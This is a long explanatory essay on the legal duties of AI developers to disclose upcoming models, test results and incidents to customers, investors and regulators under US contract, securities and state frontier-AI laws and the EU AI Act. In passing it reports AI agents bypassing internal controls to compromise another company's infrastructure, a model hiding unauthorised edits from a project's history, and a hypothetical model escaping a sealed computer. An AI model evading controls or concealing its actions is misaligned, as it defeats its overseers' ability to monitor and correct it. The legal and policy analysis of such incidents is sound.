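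In the Toshiba case, Debevoise distinguished Tele Aid because Mercedes knew the date its product would stop working. An AI model works as well the day after its successor launches as it did the day before, so a customer who complains only about the launch is like Toshiba's buyers. But if the developer has already decided to switch the old model off in April, a customer who buys a year's access in January is like the Mercedes owners. The developer should tell that customer about the shutdown, even if it says nothing about the new model.

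### What a salesperson can say

The working rule from these cases is that a seller may usually stay silent about its plans but may not make a false statement about its present intent. The usual exceptions for half-truths and exclusive knowledge apply. Kellogg's wholesaler shows that a seller's plans can matter when they defeat the purpose of the purchase.

A developer may advertise "our most capable model" while its engineers are already using a better one. The phrase is false if taken literally, but it stays true until the launch if it means the most capable model the company sells. A court would probably choose the second meaning, because a customer reading an advertisement is choosing among products it can buy. The developer can remove the doubt by writing "our most capable available model". It might also call the phrase puffery, as "best" was in Toshiba's advertising, but that argument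 is harder to make if a table of test scores appears beside the phrase.

Telling a customer "This will be our best model all year" is riskier because it states the company's intent, and it is false if the company has already scheduled a better model for May. If the company schedules that model after making the statement but before the customer signs, it must correct the statement.

Suppose a customer asks, "Are you releasing a better or cheaper model this quarter?" If a launch is scheduled, "No, nothing is planned" is a lie, and a customer that relies on it and loses money has a good fraud claim. "We don't discuss unreleased products" is legal, but it protects the secret only if staff give the same answer every time. If they say "nothing is planned" whenever that is true and refuse to answer only when a launch is near, customers will soon learn that a refusal means a launch is near.

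A developer can truthfully say it hasn't announced anything and still tell customers very little. In November 2025, VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that OpenAI had announced no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to Gend's *OpenAI Retires Older GPT Models*. OpenAI may not yet have decided to do so in November, but subscribers had no way of knowing whether it had.

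Many salespeople don't know the launch date, so one who says "I haven't heard of anything" may be honest. The Hellcat owners' negligence claim failed because they had no facts suggesting that Kuniskis should have known Dodge would build more. A developer with a launch date on its internal calendar would find that defence harder to make, since it could easily have told its staff not to reassure customers.

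### The price of signing three weeks early

Suppose a customer commits $1.2 million for twelve months to one named model. Three weeks later the developer releases a successor that is equally good and costs 20 per cent less. The remaining 49 weeks of the contract will cost the customer about $1,131,000. The same work on the successor would cost about $905,000, so the customer loses about $226,000 by being tied to the old model.

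Now suppose the customer has committed to spend $1.2 million on any of the developer's models. It switches to the new model in the fourth week, and its remaining $1,131,000 buys 25 per cent more work than it would have on the old one. The customer can do everything it planned and have $226,000 left for other work. It avoids the loss without the developer having to reveal its launch date, provided it can use the leftover money. If the balance expires after twelve months and the customer has no more work to do, it has still paid $1.2 million for work that it could have bought for about $974,000.

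A developer with a launch three weeks away has an obvious reason to offer a discount on year-long commitments to the old model. Offering a discount is not in itself a statement about the future. Toshiba's buyers alleged that it had cut prices to attract sales in its last holiday season, but their case still failed. A big enough discount can leave the customer no worse off. In the example, a discount of about 19 per cent would reduce the customer's cost to the $974,000 it would have paid by starting on monthly terms at the old price and then switching. With 10 per cent off, the customer would still lose about $106,000.

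The salesperson makes a false statement by adding, "You won't see a lower price this year," if the company has already set a lower price for the successor. An email saying the discount is for "locking customers in before launch" would also support a claim against the developer like the one over Intel's holiday-season embargo. Cautious buyers may in any case wonder why the developer is suddenly discounting one-year contracts.

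### Why developers don't announce early

The most obvious reason not to announce a better model early is that customers would wait for it. Suppose a developer signs $30 million of new commitments a month and announces a successor two months ahead. If half of its buyers wait, $30 million of contracts would be delayed, and some may go to a competitor. The standard cautionary example is Osborne Computer. In 1983, dealers reportedly stopped ordering its portable computer after hearing about the next one, though historians dispute how much this contributed to the company's bankruptcy.

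The developer's potential losses are a weak argument against a duty to disclose an upcoming model. They would arise because customers would choose differently if they knew about the model, which is usually a reason to tell them. Part of the developer's loss would be money that its customers keep.

The effect on competitors, which worried Debevoise, is a better reason for silence. A rival that knows the date and price of a launch can cut its own prices or release its own model sooner. Customers might enjoy the price cut, but a developer that loses its head start each time has less reason to hurry. The developer could brief large customers in confidence, but such briefings can leak, and securities law also applies when the news moves share prices.

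Developers have their strongest argument for not telling customers when the release plan is uncertain. If a developer promises a model for June and delivers it in September, a customer that waited has gone three months without it or paid for a stopgap. Some models never go on general sale. A company that put off buying Opus 4.6 in March 2026 to wait for Claude Mythos Preview would probably have waited in vain.

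A developer that is behind its rivals can also use announcements as a sales tactic, promising an impressive model "this autumn" to keep customers from leaving. *Phillips* suggests that the developer has misrepresented nothing if it honestly intends to deliver, even if the model never ships. If it knows that it can't deliver, the announcement is as false as denying a scheduled launch. Customers would need the developer's internal documents to tell these cases apart.

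A duty to announce every planned model would therefore produce many unreliable announcements. A more sensible duty would cover only launches with a fixed date and price, and only customers about to sign a long commitment to one named model. Even then, a right to switch models would protect the customer better than a warning, because it still works if the launch is delayed.

### What developers promise in their terms

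Developers already promise some notice, but mostly about retiring old models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. It promises at least three months for specialised variants and image models, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, which is only three months' notice for what look like generally available models.

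Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On 23 November 2026 it gave exactly 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5, so a customer that had committed to the model for a year on 1 November would have lost it in less than three months. For newer models, Anthropic also publishes the earliest possible retirement date. For Opus 5 that date is 24 July 2027, less than eight months into a year-long contract signed in December 2026.

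Customers who buy a model through another company may have different retirement dates. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud have their own retirement schedules. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells models, normally emails customers 14 days before a retirement, but it may adjust that notice period for models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Seller | Type of model | Usual notice before retirement |
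|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally available | At least 6 months |
| OpenAI | Specialised variants and image models | At least 3 months |
| OpenAI | Previews | Possibly 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Publicly released | At least 60 days |
| DigitalOcean | Models it resells | 14 days, adjustable for some suppliers |

A retirement notice doesn't tell customers which models will be on sale when the old one shuts down. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5 in December. That summer, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, but by November OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead. A customer that followed the earlier advice promptly might have to test and move its software twice.

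Some sellers replace the model automatically. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* reports that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments to begin on 9 March 2026, about three weeks before the model's retirement. This prevents an outage, but a customer that ignored the notice would be serving its users a different model, possibly one it had not tested.

OpenAI's services agreement for businesses requires it to notify customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks the contract, customers then have five business days to give notice of termination. That is very little time to find out whether an update has broken anything important. The release of a new model wouldn't trigger the clause if it only made the old one poor value, because the old one could still do everything it did before.

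Price clauses likewise focus on increases. ConductAtlas' *Price Change Notice Obligation* reports that OpenAI gives European consumers at least 30 days' notice of a higher subscription price, which takes effect at the next renewal. An older version of Anthropic's commercial terms let new rates apply 30 days after the company posted them, or sooner if the customer received notice. Business customers can negotiate different terms, and a fixed plan may delay an increase. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Jacking Up the Price for Power Users* reported in April 2026 that many enterprise customers were only beginning to notice Anthropic's usage-based pricing, introduced late the previous year, because their old plans were expiring.

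ConductAtlas also quotes a clause in Anthropic's commercial terms that lets a customer end the agreement at any time by giving notice, while Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. On those terms alone, a customer can leave when something better comes out. The customer takes on the $226,000 risk when it signs a separate one-year commitment, so it needs protection in that commitment and could ask for this clause: "If the developer releases another model during the term, the customer may spend its remaining commitment on that model at the published price, and any balance carries over for six months."

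## What must a developer tell investors, and who may trade on an unreleased model?

Investors in an AI developer are entitled to more information than its customers, but only at certain times. Unlike a customer, who can try a model before committing to it, an investor pays for future profits that nobody can inspect. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress required companies that sell shares to the public to publish the main facts about their business, and it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce the requirement.

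A company must disclose the most to investors when it sells new shares to the public. Once its shares trade on an exchange, it must report every quarter and every year, and usually within four business days of certain events, such as a bankruptcy. Between these reports, it can often withhold important news. Private companies are exempt from this regular reporting (Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues, 2025, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*), but the SEC's rules against fraud still apply to them.

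### When is an unreleased model material?

In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. That is hard to judge for an unreleased model, because it may never go on sale. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic Inc. falsely denied three times that it was discussing a merger, and shareholders who sold in the meantime missed the takeover price. Basic argued that merger talks aren't material until the two sides agree on a price and structure. The Court rejected this rule and weighed the probability of the event against its magnitude for the company as a whole.

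Suppose the staff of a developer worth $1 trillion learn something new about its next model. The model is worth $120 billion to the developer if released and nothing otherwise. Investors think a release is 90 per cent likely, so the share price already includes $108 billion for the model.

| What staff learn | Chance of release now | Fall in expected value | Share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
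| An early snapshot fails a test, and engineers expect to fix it | 88% | $2.4 billion | 0.24% |
| The finished model escapes from a sealed-off computer | 50% | $48 billion | 4.8% |
| Leadership cancels the release | 0% | $108 billion | 10.8% |

The early failure is probably immaterial, but the escape is probably material because someone who had just bought $10,000 of shares would have overpaid by $480. Courts don't use a fixed percentage to decide materiality, and no developer can estimate these odds so precisely, but a bad result clearly matters more to investors late in a model's development than early on.

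A company doesn't have to disclose a fact just because it is material. The Supreme Court said in *Basic* that silence isn't misleading without a duty to speak, and that "no comment" generally counts as silence. Basic was sued because it had denied being in merger talks. Telling an investor "We don't discuss unreleased products" is therefore as safe as telling a customer the same thing.

### Silence in a company's reports

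Investors who think a company has hidden something usually sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5. Part (b) of the rule prohibits false statements and half-truths. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that part (b) doesn't cover pure omissions.

A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a sulphur limit for ships' fuel, starting in 2020, that this oil far exceeded, but Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public reports. In February 2018 it revealed that it had lost storage business, and its shares fell by about 41 per cent. SEC rules require companies to report known trends and uncertainties that are likely to affect their results. Moab, an investor, sued, saying that Macquarie had broken these rules. The Supreme Court ruled that investors can sue under Rule 10b-5(b) only if the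 omission makes something the company did say misleading. The SEC can still take action over the omission itself.

If a listed developer leaves a failed safety test out of its quarterly report, shareholders who sue over the omission will have to identify a statement that the failure makes misleading. A statement such as "Our next model is doing well in testing" would probably be enough.

### Intel's late chip

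In July 2020 Intel announced that its next generation of chips, built on a 7-nanometre process, was about six months late. Its shares fell 16 per cent the next day. Investors sued because executives had earlier described the timeline as "unchanged" and "on track". The investors lost, as Intel's customers did in the processor case, even though their claim was based on Intel's statements rather than on its silence.

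In April 2024, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in an unsigned, unpublished opinion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Intel Defeats Investor Appeal Over Missed Moore’s Law Benchmark* (2024), the court treated the two phrases as forward-looking because the investors hadn't said that Intel specified any "intermediate checkpoints" for the chip. A 1995 law protects listed companies' forward-looking statements if they come with meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew they were false.

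A listed developer that calls its next model "on track for spring" would probably get the same protection. It would have less if its published schedule put external testing in January and it had already missed that date, because "on track" would then also describe the present. "The model has passed its cybersecurity tests" is a statement about the past, so the 1995 law doesn't protect it.

### Four days to report a cyberattack

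In 2023, the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. A company can't put off the deadline by taking unreasonably long to decide. The US Attorney General can postpone the report if disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

The rule doesn't fit AI incidents well, because it defines an incident by the danger to the reporting company's own systems or data. In July 2026, according to CNA, OpenAI said its agents had bypassed its internal controls and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Even a listed company in OpenAI's position could have argued that the danger was to Hugging Face's systems and not its own, although the failure of its own controls would have weakened that argument.

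### Selling shares to the public

A company that offers shares to the public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that buyers receive. SEC rules require the statement to cover the main risks, known uncertainties and, where material, the progress of new products. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a pure omission if the rules required the missing fact, and they don't have to prove the company intended to mislead them. The 1995 protection that helped Intel doesn't cover a company's first public offering.

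Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June 2026 and made the statement public on 26 October. It sold shares at $83 each on 18 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest offering on record according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). OpenAI also filed a confidential draft in June (Open Magazine, *ChatGPT Maker OpenAI Files Confidential IPO Papers, Timeline Unclear*, 2026), but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a September interview that it wouldn't rush to go public (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026).

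Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, a day before it announced its IPO price range, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Buyers in the offering could therefore take both models into account. If Anthropic had planned the launch for the week after the offering, its lawyers would have had to decide whether the prospectus was complete without it. Omitting good news is less risky because investors who bought too cheaply have lost nothing, but omitting a failed test or a planned delay would be much more dangerous.

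### What Anthropic's prospectus warns about

In the risk section of its IPO filing, which is more than 90 pages long, Anthropic warns that new models may arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also tells investors it uses judgement to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that it will identify every capability it should restrict. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a warning that new capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Anthropic might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense.

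A company can mislead investors, as well as customers, by warning that something could happen when it already has. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Facebook on this basis. Facebook had warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data, and the investors alleged that it knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without a decision. Anthropic seems to have been careful about this in its IPO filing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company cited its own recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that it added text on AI safety on 2 November. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains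 that SEC staff sometimes ask for such additions when they review a filing, but companies also make them on their own.

Some readers still thought the filing played down the danger. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats problems with controlling AI mostly as ordinary ones. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that it has little about risks to people other than investors and proposed a second prospectus for the public. The first prospectus can hardly serve that purpose, since it is legally meant to help people decide whether to buy shares.

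thezvi also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. On the day of the listing, though, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Shareholders will find it hard to complain about a safety delay after that. They would have a better claim if internal documents showed that Anthropic had already decided to release a model whatever its tests found.

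Even a buyer who proves an omission may not recover much. Section 11 measures the loss from the price the buyer paid or the offering price, whichever is lower. Someone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 and sues when the shares are at $70 has lost $41.50 a share but can claim no more than $13, because the offering price was $83. Buyers must also trace their shares to the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day, so a person who bought on the exchange may be unable to prove that their shares didn't come from an employee.

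### Trading on a secret model

Texas Gulf Sulphur was a real company in the position of Kronman's mining company. In November 1963 it drilled into very rich copper and zinc in Ontario. It kept the find secret while it bought the surrounding land, which a federal appeals court later accepted as a good business reason for secrecy. But some of its staff bought its shares, which rose from about $18 to $58 by the following May. In 1968 the court held that insiders who know a material secret must disclose it or not trade. An AI developer can similarly keep a new model secret from customers, but its employees may not trade its shares on that knowledge.

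Anthropic's employees therefore can't sell shares, even when they are otherwise free to, if they know that the next model has failed its tests and investors don't. To prevent such trades, companies usually limit staff to trading in short periods after quarterly results, or through plans that employees set up in advance, when they have no inside information.

A secret about one company can also move the shares of another. Strauss and colleagues note that OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify, Etsy and the chipmaker AMD sharply raised those companies' share prices while OpenAI was private. The closest legal case comes from the drug industry. In 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy it. Within minutes he bought options on Incyte, a similar company, and he made about $107,000 when the news came out. A San Francisco jury found him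 liable for insider trading in 2024, and he appealed. Medivation's policy barred staff from using its secrets to trade in other listed companies, so the result may not carry over to every employer. Even so, an engineer who sells shares in a security firm the week before launching a model that does the firm's work is taking a similar risk.

The prohibition also covers outsiders who receive the secret in confidence, such as a developer's testers and cloud suppliers. People who work out from public clues that a launch is near can trade. A listed developer also can't tip off favoured investors or analysts before everyone else. It can generally brief a customer in the ordinary course of business, but the customer's staff can't trade on what they hear.

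Employees can also bet on the launch date. Suppose a contract on a prediction market costs 20 cents and pays $1 if a model comes out by 30 June. An employee who knows the launch is on 25 June buys 10,000 contracts for $2,000 and collects $10,000. The people who took the other side lose $8,000. The date may be too minor to affect the share price, but it determines whether the contract pays. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American prediction markets, has an anti-fraud rule modelled on Rule 10b-5, and it can apply to people who bet using information they took from an employer in breach of a duty. Competitors may also learn of the launch from such bets, because they can see the contract's price jump.

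### Could securities law govern AI?

Strauss and colleagues, writing for the Social Science Research Council, want the SEC to adopt disclosure rules for AI like those it has for cyberattacks. Listed companies would report material AI incidents within four business days and describe their AI risks and governance every year. Reportable incidents might include systematic model failures, major outages and errors that affect many customers. The SEC would publish guidance on what is material and prosecute companies that exaggerate what their AI can do.

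Companies already tell investors a lot about AI, but little of it concerns incidents. The proposal examines 7,856 AI-related reports of company events from November 2022 to September 2025 and finds that almost all were about commercial ventures, such as licensing deals. It credits the cybersecurity rule with faster and more comparable reports, which is encouraging, although a company can usually recognise a break-in more easily than a gradual failure in a model.

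Anthropic and OpenAI were both private when the proposal was published in October 2025. It therefore also recommended reversing changes from 2012 that made it easier for large companies to stay private, partly by raising from 500 to 2,000 the number of shareholders at which a company must register. Anthropic has since gone public by choice, so new reporting rules would apply to it even without that reversal, but they still wouldn't apply to OpenAI.

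The proposal deliberately measures effects on a company's operations, customers and finances instead of what its models can do, on the grounds that investors, courts and legislators already understand those effects. But this means harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it affects the company's finances. Suppose a developer concludes from a test that its model has a 2 per cent chance of enabling attacks that cost hospitals $50 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the developer would have to pay a tenth of the damage, its own expected cost is $100 million, or 0.01 per cent of the value of a $1 trillion company. Lost customers and new regulation could raise that figure considerably. If they didn't, the developer could reasonably treat the test result as immaterial and leave it out of its reports.

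## Which test results and incidents must be published or reported to governments?

Under securities law, a danger to outsiders matters only to the extent that it costs the company money. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that address the danger itself, and California did so first. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for advice, which they gave in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the next bill, SB 53, as a much narrower attempt to carry out the experts' recommendations. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

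The vetoed bill would have required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to 10 per cent of computing costs for a first violation. SB 53 requires no audits and has longer reporting deadlines and much smaller fines. It also drops some requirements to disclose testing, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* points out.

### Which developers, and which dangers?

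SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later training as well as the original run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

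The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with revenue of $80 million that trained a frontier model would have to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't have to publish its risk assessments. The section on penalties covers only large developers, so it sets no fine for a start-up that fails to meet its duties.

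Nearly everything else in the law depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The danger must be foreseeable and material, and it must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
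- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage to property.

This definition leaves out most of what customers would want to know. The bank's overreaching agent might cost it $1 million a year, far less than $1 billion. A high rate of successful prompt injection is also outside the definition unless the hijacked model could cause a disaster. Hacking ability is only partly covered. If a model can attack a power grid by itself, the risk qualifies, but if it only makes a skilled criminal ten times faster, the developer can argue that a human was overseeing the attack.

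### What must the developer publish?

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover ten subjects, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous model abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and its protection of unreleased models from theft. The developer must review the plan every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

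The developer, not the state, sets the thresholds, and it breaks the law if it fails to follow its own plan. This gives regulators something to enforce in a field where they would struggle to write the tests themselves, but it also gives developers a reason to make vague promises. It would be much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise to "take appropriate steps" than a promise to withhold any model that takes over a test network in more than 20 per cent of attempts.

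Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of four things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk;
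- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took under its framework.

A system card that contains all this is enough.

The law requires only summaries, so a developer doesn't have to publish raw results such as scores, transcripts or the number of attempts. "The model did not reach our threshold for autonomous cyberattacks" may be a sufficient summary of a result. The developer must disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but not what they found. If a testing firm spent two weeks on the model and concluded that it was unsafe, the developer could argue that "an external firm tested the model for two weeks" is sufficient, though leaving out the firm's conclusion might make that sentence misleading. A developer can also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security.

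The developer must publish the report by the time it deploys the model, which means making the model available to a third party for use. Sending a model to testers doesn't count as deployment, but selling it to a few selected partners presumably does, so a limited release like that of Claude Mythos Preview would probably need a report. The developer can publish the report at the same time as the model, which gives customers no time to read it before the release.

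No provision requires the developer to revise the report if a later test goes badly. A new report is due only for a new model or a substantially modified one, and the developer explains in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

### When is a statement misleading?

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

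California's attorney general, unlike a customer suing over a half-truth, doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. If a developer announces that its tests "found no ability to attack networks autonomously" when the model took over a test network in 30 of 100 attempts, the state can act even if nobody has bought the model.

The ban doesn't cover pure omissions, and it applies only to catastrophic risk. A developer that understates how often its agent deletes files may have to answer to its customers and the Federal Trade Commission, but it doesn't violate this part of SB 53.

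### Which incidents must a developer report?

A critical safety incident is one of four events. In three of them, somebody must already have suffered harm:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
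- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The last category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to produce it.

If a foreign government stole the weights of a developer's best model, SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt. That threshold seems strange, since the state would presumably want to know sooner.

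The deception category is the only one that can apply to a near miss, and it is hard enough to interpret that two careful companies could reach different conclusions about the same log. An early version of Mythos Preview kept its unauthorised edits out of a project's history, which looked like deception, and nobody had set up a test to provoke it. But for the episode to count, Anthropic would also have to conclude that the model was trying to subvert its controls and that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

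A frontier developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the developer may not legally retaliate against them for doing so.

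The public doesn't see the reports, because they are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must produce a yearly anonymised and combined account of the incidents it has reviewed. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

### A million dollars, and no claim for customers

Fines under SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Under the vetoed bill, a developer that had spent $500 million on computing could have faced a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation. The SB 53 fine alone will hardly deter a large developer, though a lawsuit by the state would also embarrass the company and might alarm its investors.

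SB 53 doesn't give customers a right to sue, but it leaves their existing rights in place. A business that relied on a false transparency report could use the report as evidence of fraud. A consumer might argue that a violation of SB 53 was an unlawful practice under California's Unfair Competition Law, if they could show that it cost them money. Neither option helps a third party, such as a hospital that criminals attack using the developer's model.

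### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought it much closer to California's law, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

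All three use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same definition of catastrophic risk. The table draws on the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and on the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed. National Law Review's (2026) summary of the signed Illinois law matches the Senate's version on dates, deadlines, audits and penalties.

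| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Transparency report due | At or before deployment | At or before deployment | At or before deployment |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief |
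| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
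| Can customers sue under the act? | No | No | No |

The incident deadlines differ by more than the table suggests because they run from different points. If engineers find logs on 1 March 2027 that give them good reason to believe an incident has occurred, New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, by 4 March. California's 15 days run from when the developer "discovers" the incident. If the engineers finish their investigation on 10 March and the developer treats that as the discovery, it could wait until 25 March. A developer that operates in all three states will still have to meet the 72-hour deadline, and would gain little by reporting to California later.

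New York's law is also slightly stricter about the framework, which must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. The new office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so the duties may grow without new legislation. Large developers must register with the office, which will publish a list of those registered.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits in an AI law, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot tie the auditor's pay to the findings. Under the Senate's text, the auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

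The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, not whether the model is safe. A developer with an alarming model could pass if it had assessed the danger, summarised it fairly and kept its promises. Even so, publishing a flattering summary is much riskier when an auditor can compare it with the full results.

Lawyers disagree about when transparency reports become compulsory in Illinois. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives the date as 1 January 2028. The Senate's text applies that date only to the framework and the audits. But a large developer's transparency report must summarise assessments made under its framework, and Illinois doesn't require a framework before 2028, so McDermott's reading has some basis. The date matters little to a company that already publishes these reports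 for California.

### Europe asks for more, mostly in private

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, whatever the developer's revenue. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply.

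Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

Under the code, a developer writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The report must describe the developer's tests, their results and the safeguards added to the model, and explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators, which SB 53 doesn't require. For each relevant evaluation, the developer attaches at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples let an official check whether "partial success" in a hacking test meant guessing one password or taking over half the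 network.

Developers must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place the model on the European market. If the Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it submits an interim report on time. Developers have to publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive material from it. European officials therefore receive much better evidence than California's officials do, but the European public may have to rely on a system card that the company wrote with California's law in mind.

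The code also requires a developer to update the Model Report after release if it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because a new test went badly. The developer must give the update to the AI Office within five business days of completing it.

For serious incidents, the code sets deadlines according to the harm, counted from when the developer learns that its model was, or probably was, involved:

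| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A developer whose weights are stolen would therefore have to tell the AI Office within days, although nobody has been hurt.

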